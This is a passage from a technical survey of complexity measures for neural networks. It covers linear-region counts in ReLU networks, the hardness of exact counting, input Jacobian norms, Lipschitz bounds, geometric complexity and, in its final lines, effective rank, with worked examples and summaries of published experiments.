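Because the derivatives of a large network are not accessible, the experiments in the paper use a substitute for this definition. They blend only the coarse detail or only the fine detail of two images, then divide the network's sensitivity to coarse detail by its sensitivity to fine detail. A higher ratio is taken to mean a stronger simplicity bias. For a fine-tuned CLIP model with a ResNet-50, replacing the ReLUs with increasingly smooth activations raised the ratio from 1.59 to 2.42, while a version of total variation stayed at 0.31 or 0.32.

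The paper concludes that the ratio is the more informative measure. That conclusion depends on the assumption that smoother activations made the functions simpler, which a complexity measure should itself establish. The ratio also concerns frequencies within the image, whereas the Fourier measures concern how quickly the output changes as the input changes. A linear classifier that responds only to fine texture would have a ratio of zero and count as highly complex, although its output changes at a constant rate along any line between two images.

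## Counting linear regions of ReLU networks

The function of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces. On each piece the output is affine, which means it is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Researchers call the pieces linear regions and count them to measure complexity, since a function needs many flat pieces to follow a winding curve. *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) used the count to compare deep networks with shallow ones.

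### How neurons cut up the input space

A small network with inputs x and y shows where the pieces come from. Its first hidden layer computes ReLU(x), ReLU(y) and ReLU(−y). The second layer copies the last two values and computes one new one, ReLU(ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y) − ReLU(x)). The output is the new value minus ReLU(y) plus ReLU(−y), which simplifies to

f(x, y) = ReLU(y − ReLU(x)) − y.

A unit is "on" at an input if its output is positive. The first-layer units switch on or off at the lines x = 0 and y = 0, which cut the plane into four quadrants. The new second-layer unit is on when y is greater than ReLU(x). Its boundary cuts the upper right quadrant along y = x and follows the existing line y = 0 where x is negative. The boundary bends at x = 0 because a first-layer unit switches there.

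The plane now has five areas. The function is 0 in the upper left quadrant, −x above the diagonal in the upper right quadrant, and −y in the other three areas. The network has five regions or three, depending on the definition.

### Six definitions

Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, collected six definitions of "linear region" from earlier papers. The network above is one of their examples. An activation pattern lists which units are on and which are off.

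| What counts as one region | Regions in the example |
|---|---|
| All inputs with the same activation pattern, even if they form only a line or a point | 7 |
| The same, but only if the inputs fill an area (or a volume, with more inputs) | 5 |
| One convex piece, when as few convex pieces as possible divide up the space | 4 |
| A largest possible open connected set on which the function is affine | 3 |
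| A largest possible closed connected set that fills an area and on which the function is affine | 3 |
| All inputs that share one affine formula over some area, connected or not | 3 |

The count of seven includes the two halves of the horizontal axis, where ReLU(y) and ReLU(−y) are both off. The count of four arises because the three areas with the formula −y form one non-convex area, which takes two convex pieces to cover.

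The last three definitions differ on other functions. A tent-shaped function of one input is zero, rises, falls and is zero again, so it has four connected regions but only three affine formulas. The function ReLU(x) + ReLU(−y) − ReLU(x − y) is zero on two opposite quadrants that touch only at the origin. It has five regions under the closed definition, which joins these quadrants into one region, and six under the open definition, which keeps them separate. Stargalla and colleagues prove that the count never increases from one row of the table to the next.

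The first two definitions depend on the weights as well as the function. Adding a hidden unit whose outgoing weight is zero can create new activation patterns without changing any output. But the doubling-and-halving trick changes none of the six counts, because it never changes whether a unit is on.

### Why exact counting is hard

For a network with one hidden layer, an algorithm can easily decide whether there is more than one region by grouping the units that switch along the same line or plane and checking whether their bends cancel. Counting the regions exactly is much harder. Stargalla and colleagues prove that it is #P-hard under all six definitions, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. No efficient method is known for that problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

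For networks with two hidden layers, even deciding whether there is more than one region is NP-complete under the last four definitions. The proof turns a logical formula into a network whose output is zero everywhere except for a small bump around each 0/1 input that satisfies the formula. If no input satisfies it, the output is zero everywhere and there is only one region. A fast test for one-region functions, the simplest under this measure, would therefore give a fast way to decide whether any such formula can be satisfied.

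Approximating the number of regions is also hard in the worst case. The proof can use a network with three hidden layers and n inputs in which each satisfying input produces 2^n regions. The network then has one region if there is no satisfying input and at least 2^n + 1 otherwise. An efficient method guaranteed to come within a smaller factor of the true count could tell these two cases apart. These proofs use networks built to be difficult, and Stargalla and colleagues leave open whether counting is easier for networks trained by gradient descent.

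### Folding

In a network with n inputs and one hidden layer of N units, each unit cuts the input space along one hyperplane, which is a line when there are two inputs and a plane when there are three. The largest possible number of regions is

C(N,0) + C(N,1) + ... + C(N,n),

where C(N,j) is the number of ways to choose j units out of N. Three lines can cut the plane into 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions, and with a single input, N units give at most N + 1.

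Deeper networks can do far better by folding, as Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) showed in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*. A layer that computes the absolute value of x sends x and −x to the same number. Whatever the later layers do to positive inputs, they also do in mirror image to negative ones, much as one cut through a folded sheet of paper leaves two holes. A layer of p units can fold an interval p times by computing the sawtooth

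h(x) = ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − 1) + 2ReLU(x − 2) − ... ± 2ReLU(x − (p − 1)).

This function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 as x goes to 2, and continues in the same way up to x = p. Each of the p intervals covers the whole range from 0 to 1, so the next layer's pieces appear p times over. The numbers of folds multiply from layer to layer. If L hidden layers have widths n_1 to n_L, each at least n, the maximum number of regions is at least

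⌊n_1/n⌋^n × ... × ⌊n_(L−1)/n⌋^n × [C(n_L,0) + ... + C(n_L,n)],

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With one input and 40 hidden units, a single layer gives at most 41 regions. Ten layers of four units can give at least 4^9 × 5, which is about 1.3 million. No arrangement of N units can give more than 2^N, because each unit is either on or off.

The function's 1.3 million linear pieces are copies of a few originals, so it has a short description. Montúfar and colleagues suggest that constraining the pieces in this way may help deep networks generalize. The repetition is also a reason not to treat the number of regions as an estimate of compressibility.

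### Typical counts are much lower

The folding bound concerns the best possible weights. At the other extreme, a network whose weights are all zero has a single region. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, asked where ordinary networks fall between these extremes. They proved that for randomly initialized ReLU networks, the average number of regions along a line segment is roughly proportional to

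length of the segment × number of neurons.

With ordinary random weights, depth affects the number of boundaries only through the number of neurons it adds. A neuron creates a new boundary wherever its incoming signal crosses its threshold, and the signal does not rise and fall often enough along the line to cross it many times. Each neuron therefore adds a roughly constant number of boundaries, whereas each layer in the folding construction multiplies the number already there.

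Hanin and Rolnick also tested how fragile folding is. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a deep network that computes a sawtooth with exponentially many teeth, and most of the linear regions disappeared. Montúfar and colleagues had argued that a small enough change to the weights never reduces the number of regions. Both results can hold, because "small enough" may mean far smaller than 0.1.

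The number of regions can grow linearly with the number of units along a line but exponentially in the whole space. For example, if N units cut an N-dimensional space along N hyperplanes in general position, they divide it into 2^N regions, but a straight line crosses each hyperplane at most once and so passes through at most N + 1 regions. The theorem does show that random deep networks don't fold their inputs in the way the exponential bound requires, because a network that did would have exponentially many pieces even along a line.

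To see whether training changes the number of regions, Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks on MNIST digits and counted the regions exactly along lines through the origin and a random training image. Before training, there was about one region per neuron. The number fell slightly early in training and then rose again. It stayed within a small factor of its initial value over 20 epochs (passes through the training data). The average distance from an input to the nearest boundary moved in the opposite direction and stayed between about 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of neurons.

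They suggest that regions may grow while a network learns general patterns and shrink while it memorizes individual examples, but they call this speculation. The networks reached 95% to 98% test accuracy with roughly as many regions along a line as they had before training, so the number of regions is a poor candidate for explaining which function a network learned.

### Parity as a sawtooth

Among the six test functions, parity has the highest total influence and the greatest DNF length, but it needs only a few linear regions. Let s be the sum of the seven input bits. The sawtooth with p = 7 is 0 when s is even and 1 when s is odd, so it computes parity:

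ReLU(s) − 2ReLU(s − 1) + 2ReLU(s − 2) − ... + 2ReLU(s − 6).

At s = 3, for example, this gives 3 − 4 + 2 = 1. The network has one hidden layer of seven units, each with an incoming weight of 1 from every bit. Between s = 0 and s = 7 its function has seven linear pieces, which are parallel slices of the seven-dimensional cube. Seven hyperplanes in general position would cut seven-dimensional space into 128 regions. A function whose output changes at every flipped bit can therefore have very few regions.

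The count of seven is a property of this network, not of parity. A Boolean function fixes the outputs only at the 128 corners of the cube, but a ReLU network also gives outputs everywhere in between. Another network could compute the number v that the bits represent in binary, which is also a weighted sum of the bits, and join the 128 outputs with line segments in order of v. Parity is never the same for three consecutive values of v, so no two neighbouring segments merge and the function has 127 pieces. The two networks agree on every Boolean input, but the second has about 18 times as many regions within the cube.

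One could avoid the ambiguity by taking the smallest count over all continuous functions that match the truth table. Under that rule, a constant function and a function that returns a single bit each have one region, majority has at most three (flat at 0, rising between s = 3 and s = 4, flat at 1), and parity has at most seven. The joining method shows that no seven-bit function needs more than 127. But this minimum is the same for every network that fits the truth table, so it does not describe what a particular network has learned between the corners. It also depends on whether the function must output the labels themselves or only a score with the correct sign. If only the sign matters, majority needs a single region, because s − 3.5 is affine.

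### Estimating the count in larger networks

Nobody can count all the regions of a large network, so researchers look at small parts of the input space, most simply a line. Hanin and Rolnick found every boundary crossing along a line exactly by working through the network layer by layer. An easier method is to count the distinct activation patterns at equally spaced points, but this misses any region that fits between two points. In *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022) avoid most of this loss by calculating the distance to the next boundary and stepping just past it. Their method finds every region longer than a chosen minimum step and works on convolutional networks such as ResNet18. However, all line methods miss what the network does in other directions, and their results depend on the choice of line.

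A plane also shows the shapes of the regions. But an MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a plane leaves out 782 dimensions, and most points on a plane through a few images look nothing like digits.

The third approach concentrates on the neighbourhoods of data points. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024) counts how many neurons' boundaries cut through a small neighbourhood of each point, and compares this count with exact region counts from the program SplineCAM. Counting cuts takes little compute, but the number of cuts does not determine the number of regions. For example, ten straight cuts make 11 regions if they are parallel and up to 1,024 if they all cross in a space of ten or more dimensions. The count also depends on the radius chosen for the neighbourhood, because boundaries outside it are ignored.

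### Do all regions contribute equally?

Counting linear regions gives a sharp corner the same weight as an almost invisible bend. On the interval from −1 to 1, the absolute value of x has two pieces, while a zigzag with 100 teeth of height 0.01 has 200 pieces and is nearly flat. Gamba and colleagues therefore compare the count with a measure they call absolute deviation, which is the area between the network's output along a path and the straight line joining its outputs at the two ends. This area is 1 for the absolute value and 0.01 for the zigzag.

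They measured the number of regions and the deviation for an eight-layer convolutional network (VGG8) and for ResNet18, both trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. Each of their 1,024 paths started at a training image and passed through slightly shifted copies of it. Some networks were trained with random labels on part or all of the training set, which should require a more irregular function. With 20% random labels, the deviation was higher than with clean labels on essentially every path in both architectures. The number of regions was higher on 95% of paths for ResNet18 but on none for VGG8, where it fell. Across paths, the rank correlation between the two measures ranged only from −0.15 to 0.27.

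The clearest difference appeared when the group trained ResNet18 networks of increasing width on data with 20% random labels. As width increased, test error fell, rose to a peak at the width where the network could just fit all the training labels, and then fell again, a pattern known as double descent. The deviation also peaked at that width and then fell, meaning that the linear functions on neighbouring regions became more alike, even though the number of regions kept growing.

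This is strong evidence against using the plain count to compare trained networks, but weaker evidence for replacing it with absolute deviation. Doubling a network's outputs doubles its deviation, so differences in output size could account for part of the result. The paths also cover only small shifts of training images. Novak and co-authors had earlier found that region crossings correlate only weakly with generalization in fully connected networks.

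Counting regions is still useful in practice when extra regions directly make a problem harder to solve. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) considers optimization problems that contain a trained network, for which the number of regions is highly relevant even if many of the linear pieces are nearly identical.

In *On the Number of Linear Functions Composing Deep Neural Network*, Takai, Sannai and Cordonnier (2020) propose counting repeated pieces only once. They start with networks whose output stays the same when the inputs are reordered. Such a network can express far fewer functions than a fully connected one of the same size. But with one hidden layer, the maximum number of regions grows similarly for both, because a symmetrical function repeats the same pieces in many places. Takai and colleagues treat two pieces as the same if a shift, rotation or reflection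 maps one region and its linear function onto the other region and its function. They compare the usual count to the number of pixels in an image and theirs to the number of colours.

Under this measure, the absolute value of x has one piece because its two halves are mirror images. Parity's sawtooth, as a function of the sum s from 0 to 7, also has one piece, as does a straight line. The measure removes the redundancy that folding creates, but it still counts two pieces as different even if their slopes differ by only a millionth, so it would not fix the problem that Gamba and colleagues found.

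Janik and Witaszczyk (2020), in *Complexity for deep neural networks and other characteristics of deep feature representations*, weight activation patterns by how often real data produce them. Their complexity for a layer is the entropy

H = −Σ p(z) log2 p(z),

where p(z) is the fraction of the data that gives the pattern z. A neuron that is always on or always off adds nothing. Ten neurons that switch together on half of the data contribute one bit in total, not ten. In the parity network, each value of the sum gives its own activation pattern, and over all 128 inputs the entropy is about 2.4 bits out of a possible 7. This measure ignores regions that no data reach, but it does not record how much the function changes between one pattern and the next.

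### Regions near the data during training

Later work tracked the density of regions near data points over much longer training. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* reports that the density around training images rises to a peak and then falls late in training, as the region boundaries move towards the network's decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. The paper calls this region migration. Migration comes sooner with more training data, while random labels delay the initial rise in density. The late fall coincides with better adversarial robustness (resistance to small input changes chosen to cause errors).

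These results need not conflict with those of Hanin and Rolnick, who trained for only 20 epochs and counted along whole lines from the origin. If region boundaries move from the data towards the decision boundary, their density near the data can fall without much change in their total number.

Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, give the density a definition that is easier to analyse. They add small Gaussian noise to every bias, which blurs the boundaries, and average the resulting density of boundaries over the data. This local complexity is approximately

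LC ≈ Σ_i E[ ‖∇z_i(x)‖ × ρ_i(z_i(x)) ],

where z_i(x) is the signal that reaches neuron i at input x, ∇z_i(x) is its gradient, and ρ_i is the Gaussian density centred on the neuron's threshold. The sum leaves out neurons that cannot affect the output at x. A neuron adds a lot if its signal is close to its threshold at many data points and changes quickly there.

Patel and Montúfar trained a network with 200 neurons per layer on 1,000 MNIST images, starting from unusually large weights. Late in training, local complexity and the average size of the output's gradient both fell, and robustness improved. Stronger weight decay typically gave lower local complexity. They also prove that local complexity gives an upper bound on the average gradient size, but the bound also depends on how strongly the later layers can amplify a signal, which changes during training. In some of their experiments, local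 complexity and the average gradient size did not rise and fall together.

A drawback of the blurring is that local complexity can change even when the function and its regions do not. After the doubling-and-halving trick, the same noise moves a neuron's boundary only half as far. Patel and Montúfar expect networks with simpler regions near the data to generalize better, but they leave a bound on the generalization gap to future work.

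## Input Jacobian norms

Researchers use the input Jacobian to measure how steep the function is on each linear region, which a count of the regions does not show. If a network f has d inputs and k outputs, its Jacobian J(x) at the input x is the k × d matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the derivative of output i with respect to input j. When the input moves by a small step v, the output moves by approximately J(x)v.

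Two norms reduce the matrix to a single number:

‖J‖_F = √(Σ J_ij²) and ‖J‖_2 = the largest value of ‖Jv‖ over all steps v of length 1.

The spectral norm, ‖J‖_2, measures how sensitive the output is to a small input change in the worst-case direction, while the Frobenius norm, ‖J‖_F, measures its sensitivity to small changes in random directions. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) point out in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* that adding Gaussian noise of small variance ε to every input coordinate moves the output by an average squared distance of about ε‖J‖_F².

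A network with two hidden units shows the difference. Its inputs are x and y, its hidden units compute h1 = ReLU(x + y) and h2 = ReLU(x − y), and its outputs are h1 + h2 and h1 − h2.

| Input (x, y) | Units that are on | Outputs nearby | Rows of the Jacobian | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | both | 2x and 2y | (2, 0) and (0, 2) | 2.83 | 2 |
| (1, 2) | only h1 | x + y and x + y | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |

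At (2, 1), a small step in any direction moves the output twice as far as the input. At (1, 2), only a small step along the diagonal does this, and a small step perpendicular to the diagonal leaves the output unchanged. The spectral norm is the same at both inputs, but the Frobenius norm is lower at (1, 2).

For image classifiers, a step in the worst direction changes the output much more than a typical step does. A CIFAR-10 classifier outputs only ten class scores, so at most ten of the 3,072 independent input directions affect them. A random step therefore changes the scores at least 17 times less, in root mean square, than the worst step of the same length. *Neural Expansion* (2026) reports a similar concentration in the last hidden layer of a trained CIFAR-10 network, whose Jacobian typically had only 10 to 15 directions with an effect clearly above zero.

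### One input, the data or every input

The norm at one input measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in that input. An average over the data describes the network's typical sensitivity, and a maximum over all possible inputs gives a guarantee by bounding the sensitivity everywhere. Suppose the norm is 1 at 9,999 data points and 1,000 at another. The average is about 1.1, which describes most of the points well but can't serve as a guarantee because the maximum is at least 1,000.

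The Lipschitz constant provides the guarantee. It is the smallest C for which ‖f(a) − f(b)‖ ≤ C‖a − b‖ for every pair of inputs a and b. For a ReLU network, it is the largest spectral norm among the linear pieces, as *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) notes. In the two-unit example, the constant is 2.

Computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, so researchers bound it from both sides. The usual upper bound is the product of the spectral norms of all the weight matrices. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this arguably the most popular bound for large networks, but says it can be far too high. For example, a network can compute the absolute value of x as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its two weight matrices each have norm √2, so the bound is 2, although the slope never exceeds 1. The bound is too high because it allows for both units being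 active at once, which never happens. Ten copies of this network applied in sequence still compute the absolute value, but the bound rises to 1,024.

The simplest lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is the largest Jacobian norm at the data points. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) compared this bound with an upper bound for a classifier with two inputs, few enough to sample the whole input square densely. The lower bound was 135.8, the largest Jacobian norm among a million sampled points was 144.2, and the upper bound was 389.1. The function was steepest near the decision boundary, which ran close to the training points. For ResNet50, a large convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs, the two bounds differed by about 40 orders of magnitude.

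Khromov and Singh argue that the lower bound is more informative than the upper bound. They blended the 1,000 images with the highest norms to look for inputs where a ResNet18 is steeper, and the norms rose by less than a factor of two. This supports the lower bound as a description of behaviour near the data, but gives no guarantee beyond it, because blends of photographs are a tiny part of the input space.

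They also found that training makes networks steeper. On a small benchmark, the lower bound grew 63-fold during training for a network with 256 hidden units per layer and 40-fold for one with 65,536. By this measure, the trained function is much more complex than the random function it started as.

### Novak and colleagues' survey of fully connected networks

Novak and colleagues tested whether less sensitive networks generalize better. In their largest experiment, they trained 335,671 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. The networks had up to 65 layers and 65,536 units per layer. They varied in activation function, optimizer, learning rate, batch size and initial weights, and some were trained on random labels. Most comparisons include only networks that fitted their training set perfectly, so that a failure to fit would not be mistaken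 for a failure to generalize.

The softmax function converts a classifier's raw scores, or logits, f_i into probabilities, p_i = e^(f_i) / Σ e^(f_j). Novak and colleagues averaged the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of these probabilities over the test images, a calculation that needs no labels.

Novak and colleagues first compared sensitivity near the training data and away from it, using 20-layer networks trained on MNIST digits. They followed three kinds of ellipse through the input space: random ones, ones through three training images of different digits, and ones through three training images of the same digit. Along random ellipses, the Jacobian norm was roughly constant. On the other ellipses, it fell sharply near each training image, and between images it was higher if the digits differed. An average over all possible inputs would therefore have described the network's sensitivity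 in a region where it is never used. They illustrate this with the function x³ sin(x), which looks more complex than x but stays below 10^(-8) between −0.01 and 0.01.

As a second measure, they counted region crossings, the points where a hidden unit switches on or off, along a closed path through 28 horizontally shifted copies of a test image. Crossings were also rarer near training images than elsewhere.

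Next they compared pairs of networks that differed in one respect. Networks trained with true labels, data augmentation (training on shifted and mirrored copies), ReLUs or small batches had smaller generalization gaps and lower Jacobian norms than their counterparts. The crossing count was also lower for these networks, except in the comparison of small-batch with full-batch training.

Across networks of all sizes, the Jacobian norm correlated with the generalization gap on every dataset in the study. The crossing count did not generally correlate with the gap, either for 2,160 networks on CIFAR-10 or for 2,097 on CIFAR-100, because it depends strongly on the number of neurons. The Jacobian has the same dimensions in every network for a given task, which makes networks of different sizes easier to compare.

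The survey is large, but it covers only fully connected image classifiers. Novak and colleagues interpret the correlation as a sign that natural image classes are robust to small changes, and caution against assuming this for tasks such as weather forecasting.

### Multiplying the logits by ten

Multiplying every logit by 10 multiplies the norm of the logit Jacobian by 10 but leaves every predicted label unchanged, because the largest logit remains the largest. The effect on the probabilities varies by input.

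With two classes, let z be the first class's logit minus the second's. The probability of the first class is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the gradient of p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of z. If the gradient of z has length 1, the length of the gradient of p is as follows.

| z before | p before | Gradient of p before | p after | Gradient of p after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.249 | 0.73 | 1.97 |
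| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 0.99995 | 0.00045 |

Multiplying the logits by ten makes the gradient of the probability p steeper where p was between about 0.41 and 0.59, and flatter everywhere else. A network that is already fairly sure of most images will therefore look simpler if one measures its probabilities, and ten times as complex if one measures its logits, even though its decision boundary has not moved.

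The factor p(1 − p) also means that the softmax norm may mostly measure confidence. Novak and colleagues derive that, with many classes, the gradient of the correct class's probability is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), where p is now that probability, if the gradients of the logits are about equally large for all classes and images. On 1,000 test images, the measured norms followed this relation closely. The factor is close to zero whether the network is confidently right or confidently wrong, so some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones. However, the images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified.

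An average over the test set then partly measures how many test images the network classifies with low confidence. Networks that generalize badly probably have more of these images, so the average would correlate somewhat with the generalization gap even if all the networks had equally steep logits. Novak and colleagues mention in a footnote that the logit Jacobian predicted test performance less well, which fits this explanation.

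Confidence cannot explain all of these findings. Region crossings, which do not depend on the scale of the logits, also became rarer near the training images, so the networks do behave differently on and off the data. It is less certain how much of the correlation with the generalization gap would remain after controlling for confidence.

### Other architectures

In *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020), Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran extend the comparison to convolutional networks, including the VGG and ResNet families, and to a regression task on house prices. They add Gaussian noise to each test image, average the resulting change over all the logits, and compute the variance S of this average over images and noise. For small noise, S is roughly the noise variance times the mean squared gradient of the average logit.

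They trained convolutional networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images until the training loss was almost zero. On a logarithmic scale, S and the test loss had a correlation of 0.97. Batch normalization, dropout and max-pooling lowered both S and the test loss.

Forouzesh and colleagues also explain why S and the test loss should be related. With clean labels, the expected squared error consists of a bias, which they neglect because the training loss is near zero, and a variance, which is how much predictions differ between training runs. A ReLU network without offsets satisfies f(x) = J(x)x, so weights that magnify noise in the input magnify the input itself by a similar factor. The variance is then roughly proportional to S, and the test loss to √S. The argument, which Forouzesh and colleagues call crude, treats trained weights as independent random numbers.

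Subtracting the average logit from every logit would make S zero without changing any probability, so S works only because the logits of ordinary networks do not cancel in this way.

For VGG and ResNet networks trained on CIFAR-10, they compared how well four measures correlate with test loss.

| Measure | On the logits | On the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian norm | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| S | 0.65 | 0.38 |

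Logits worked better than probabilities here, the reverse of what Novak and colleagues found. Forouzesh and colleagues attribute this to confident mistakes, for which the probabilities barely change with the input even though the loss is high. The studies also compare networks by different measures, since Novak and colleagues use the accuracy gap, which does not depend on the scale of the logits, and Forouzesh and colleagues use the test loss, which does. Larger logits increase the loss on each mistake and also raise S.

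On MNIST, Forouzesh and colleagues calibrated their networks by dividing each network's logits by a constant, so that its confidence better matched its accuracy. The correlation between S and the test loss fell only from 0.96 to 0.84. Before calibration, the correlation between S and the fraction of misclassified images was −0.76, meaning that more sensitive networks made fewer mistakes. After calibration it was 0.09, almost no relation. In this experiment, a higher S went with a higher loss but not with more mistakes, so the correlation of 0.97 on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence that less sensitive networks classify better.

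### Geometric complexity

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, use the logits and the training data. Their geometric complexity (GC) is the mean squared Frobenius norm,

GC(f, D) = (1/|D|) × Σ ‖J(x)‖_F², summed over the inputs x in the dataset D.

If half the data lie near (2, 1) in the two-unit example and half near (1, 2), GC is (8 + 4)/2 = 6. For a ReLU network, GC weights each linear piece by the share of the data on it, so a piece without data has no effect. A barely visible bend hardly changes GC, though it increases a count of regions.

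For a function of one variable, GC is related to the length of the curve. The curve has length √(1 + f′²) per unit of x, which is about 1 + f′²/2 when the slope f′ is small. The approximation fails for steep functions. At a slope of 10, the true value is about 10, but the approximation gives 51. Squaring also gives extreme points more influence. In the earlier example of 10,000 points, the average norm is 1.1 and the average squared norm is about 101, although Khromov and Singh describe the average spectral norm as equivalent to GC.

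Dherin and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates and batch sizes. Networks trained with larger learning rates or smaller batches had lower geometric complexity (GC) and higher test accuracy, although every network reached zero training loss. When they widened the network, GC followed the same double-descent curve as the test loss. Stronger weight penalties also lowered GC.

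Their explanation starts from an earlier result that gradient descent with learning rate h behaves as if the loss contained an extra term, (h/4)‖∇L‖², where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the weights. Larger learning rates therefore favour weights at which the output is less sensitive to weight changes. They then prove that the output's squared gradient with respect to the inputs is at most its squared gradient with respect to the weights, divided by a factor that depends on the layers. Larger learning rates therefore also favour low sensitivity to the inputs only if this factor does not shrink too quickly during training, which the theorem does not guarantee.

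Adding GC to the loss as a penalty raised test accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10. This is better evidence of a causal role than a correlation would be, although the penalty also limits the size of the logits.

Output scale complicates two of their other findings. Deep networks with random weights have a GC close to zero because their outputs are close to zero everywhere. Multiplying those outputs by 1,000 would multiply GC by a million without changing the function's shape, so the low initial GC is not evidence of a bias towards simple shapes. GC also fell as Dherin and colleagues added noise to the training labels, whereas Novak and colleagues found higher sensitivity in networks that had memorized random labels. One possible reason is that a network that does not memorize the wrong labels does best with less confident predictions, and therefore smaller logits.

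Recent papers have mostly applied GC to new settings. *On residual network depth* (2025) derives an approximate formula for networks with residual connections. Under this formula, giving more weight to what each layer adds can lower GC, making the function less complex. *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (2025) considers models that predict both a value and its uncertainty, and penalizes the squared gradients of both functions. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) notes that the exact average over a high-dimensional input space is intractable for deep networks, so the practical estimate is the average over the training points.

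### Dividing by the margin

An obvious fix for the scale problem is to divide √GC by something that grows with the logits, such as an example's margin (the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit). Multiplying the logits by 10 multiplies both √GC and the margin by 10, so their ratio stays the same.

Munn, Dherin and Gonzalvo (2023), in *A Margin-based Multiclass Generalization Bound via Geometric Complexity*, prove a bound on the error rate with this property. With m training examples and k classes, the error on new data is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

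(share of training examples with margin below γ) + 36√(kπ) × (a + √(ρ × GC/δ)) / (γm) + 3√(log(2/δ)/(2m)),

where a limits the size of the average output, ρ depends on the data distribution, and GC is an average over that whole distribution. If the logits grow tenfold, a, √GC and γ can all grow tenfold and the bound does not move. In their experiment with ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, GC rose during training, and dividing it by the margin removed the growth.

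*Measuring Generalization with Optimal Transport* (2021) predicts generalization from margins divided by an estimate of the Lipschitz constant. Using the largest Jacobian norm on the training set as the estimate gave a better score than using the product of spectral norms in 13 of 16 comparisons. This agrees with Khromov and Singh's preference for the lower bound.

### A parity network with zero complexity

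None of these repairs helps with a function that is flat at the data and irregular elsewhere. One example is a network that computes seven-bit parity from the sum of the bits, s. Its output is constant when s is within 0.25 of a whole number and rises or falls linearly in between. A single hidden layer of 14 ReLU units can compute this function, with two units for each of the seven ramps.

The Jacobian is zero at all 128 inputs, so GC is zero, the same as for a constant function. By GC, parity is therefore less complex than the function that returns x1, which has a GC of 1, even though parity has the highest possible total influence. Adding a thousand narrow spikes to each ramp of the network would not change GC.

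The Lipschitz constant does detect the ramps. Each ramp has a slope of 2 in s, and s has a gradient of length √7, so the constant is 2√7, or about 5.3. Averaging the Jacobian norm over points between the corners also detects them. If s were spread evenly from 0 to 7, half the points would lie on ramps and the mean squared norm would be 14.

To prove their bound, Munn and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that the variance of any function's output is at most ρ times its mean squared gradient. Isolated data points violate this assumption, since parity has a variance of ¼ and a gradient of zero. Munn and colleagues argue that most image distributions are connected, because one image can change smoothly into another, so a function that takes different values on two images must be steep somewhere between them.

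Trained networks somewhat resemble the parity example, since Novak and colleagues found them flatter near training images than between them. But the flatness extends beyond the training images, since Forouzesh and colleagues found, for a few architectures, that S was practically the same on the training and test sets. An unusually low value on the training set alone would be a warning sign. Comparing the two sets takes little computation and would detect this, but it would miss irregularity in places that neither set reaches.

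## Effective rank and intrinsic dimension

A Jacobian norm measures how strongly a network responds to a change in its input, while rank counts the independent directions in that response. Researchers apply rank to weight matrices, Jacobians and, most often, representations. For a representation, they run N inputs through the network and record the activity of the n units in one hidden layer in an n × N matrix.

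The singular values of a matrix, σ_1, σ_2 and so on, are the factors by which it stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions. For a matrix of activities centred on zero, the squared singular values are proportional to the variance along each direction. The table shows four common measures for a matrix A with singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1, and a matrix B with singular values 10 and 5.

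| Measure | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebraic rank | number of non-zero singular values | 4 | 2 |
| Effective rank | exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i), where p_i = σ_i / Σ σ_j | 2.21 | 1.89 |
| Stable rank | Σ σ_i² / (largest σ)² | 1.03 | 1.25 |
| Participation ratio | (Σ σ_i²)² / Σ σ_i⁴ | 1.06 | 1.47 |

Algebraic rank counts a singular value of 0.000001 the same as one of 10, so it is of little use for trained networks, in which few singular values are exactly zero. The other three measures equal the algebraic rank when all the non-zero singular values are the same size, and approach 1 when one dominates. Multiplying the matrix by a non-zero constant changes none of the four.

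Which matrix uses more directions depends on the measure. A has the higher effective rank because its three small singular values make up 23% of the total. Stable rank and participation ratio square the singular values first, which reduces that share to 3%, so B scores higher on both.

### Depth and the rank of representations

*The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks* (Huh et al., 2021) conjectures that deeper networks tend towards representations of low effective rank because a larger share of their weight space produces such representations. The paper computes a Gram matrix K from the activity of the last hidden layer, where entry K_ij is the cosine of the angle between the activity vectors for inputs i and j. If all inputs produce activity in the same direction, every entry is 1 and K has rank 1.

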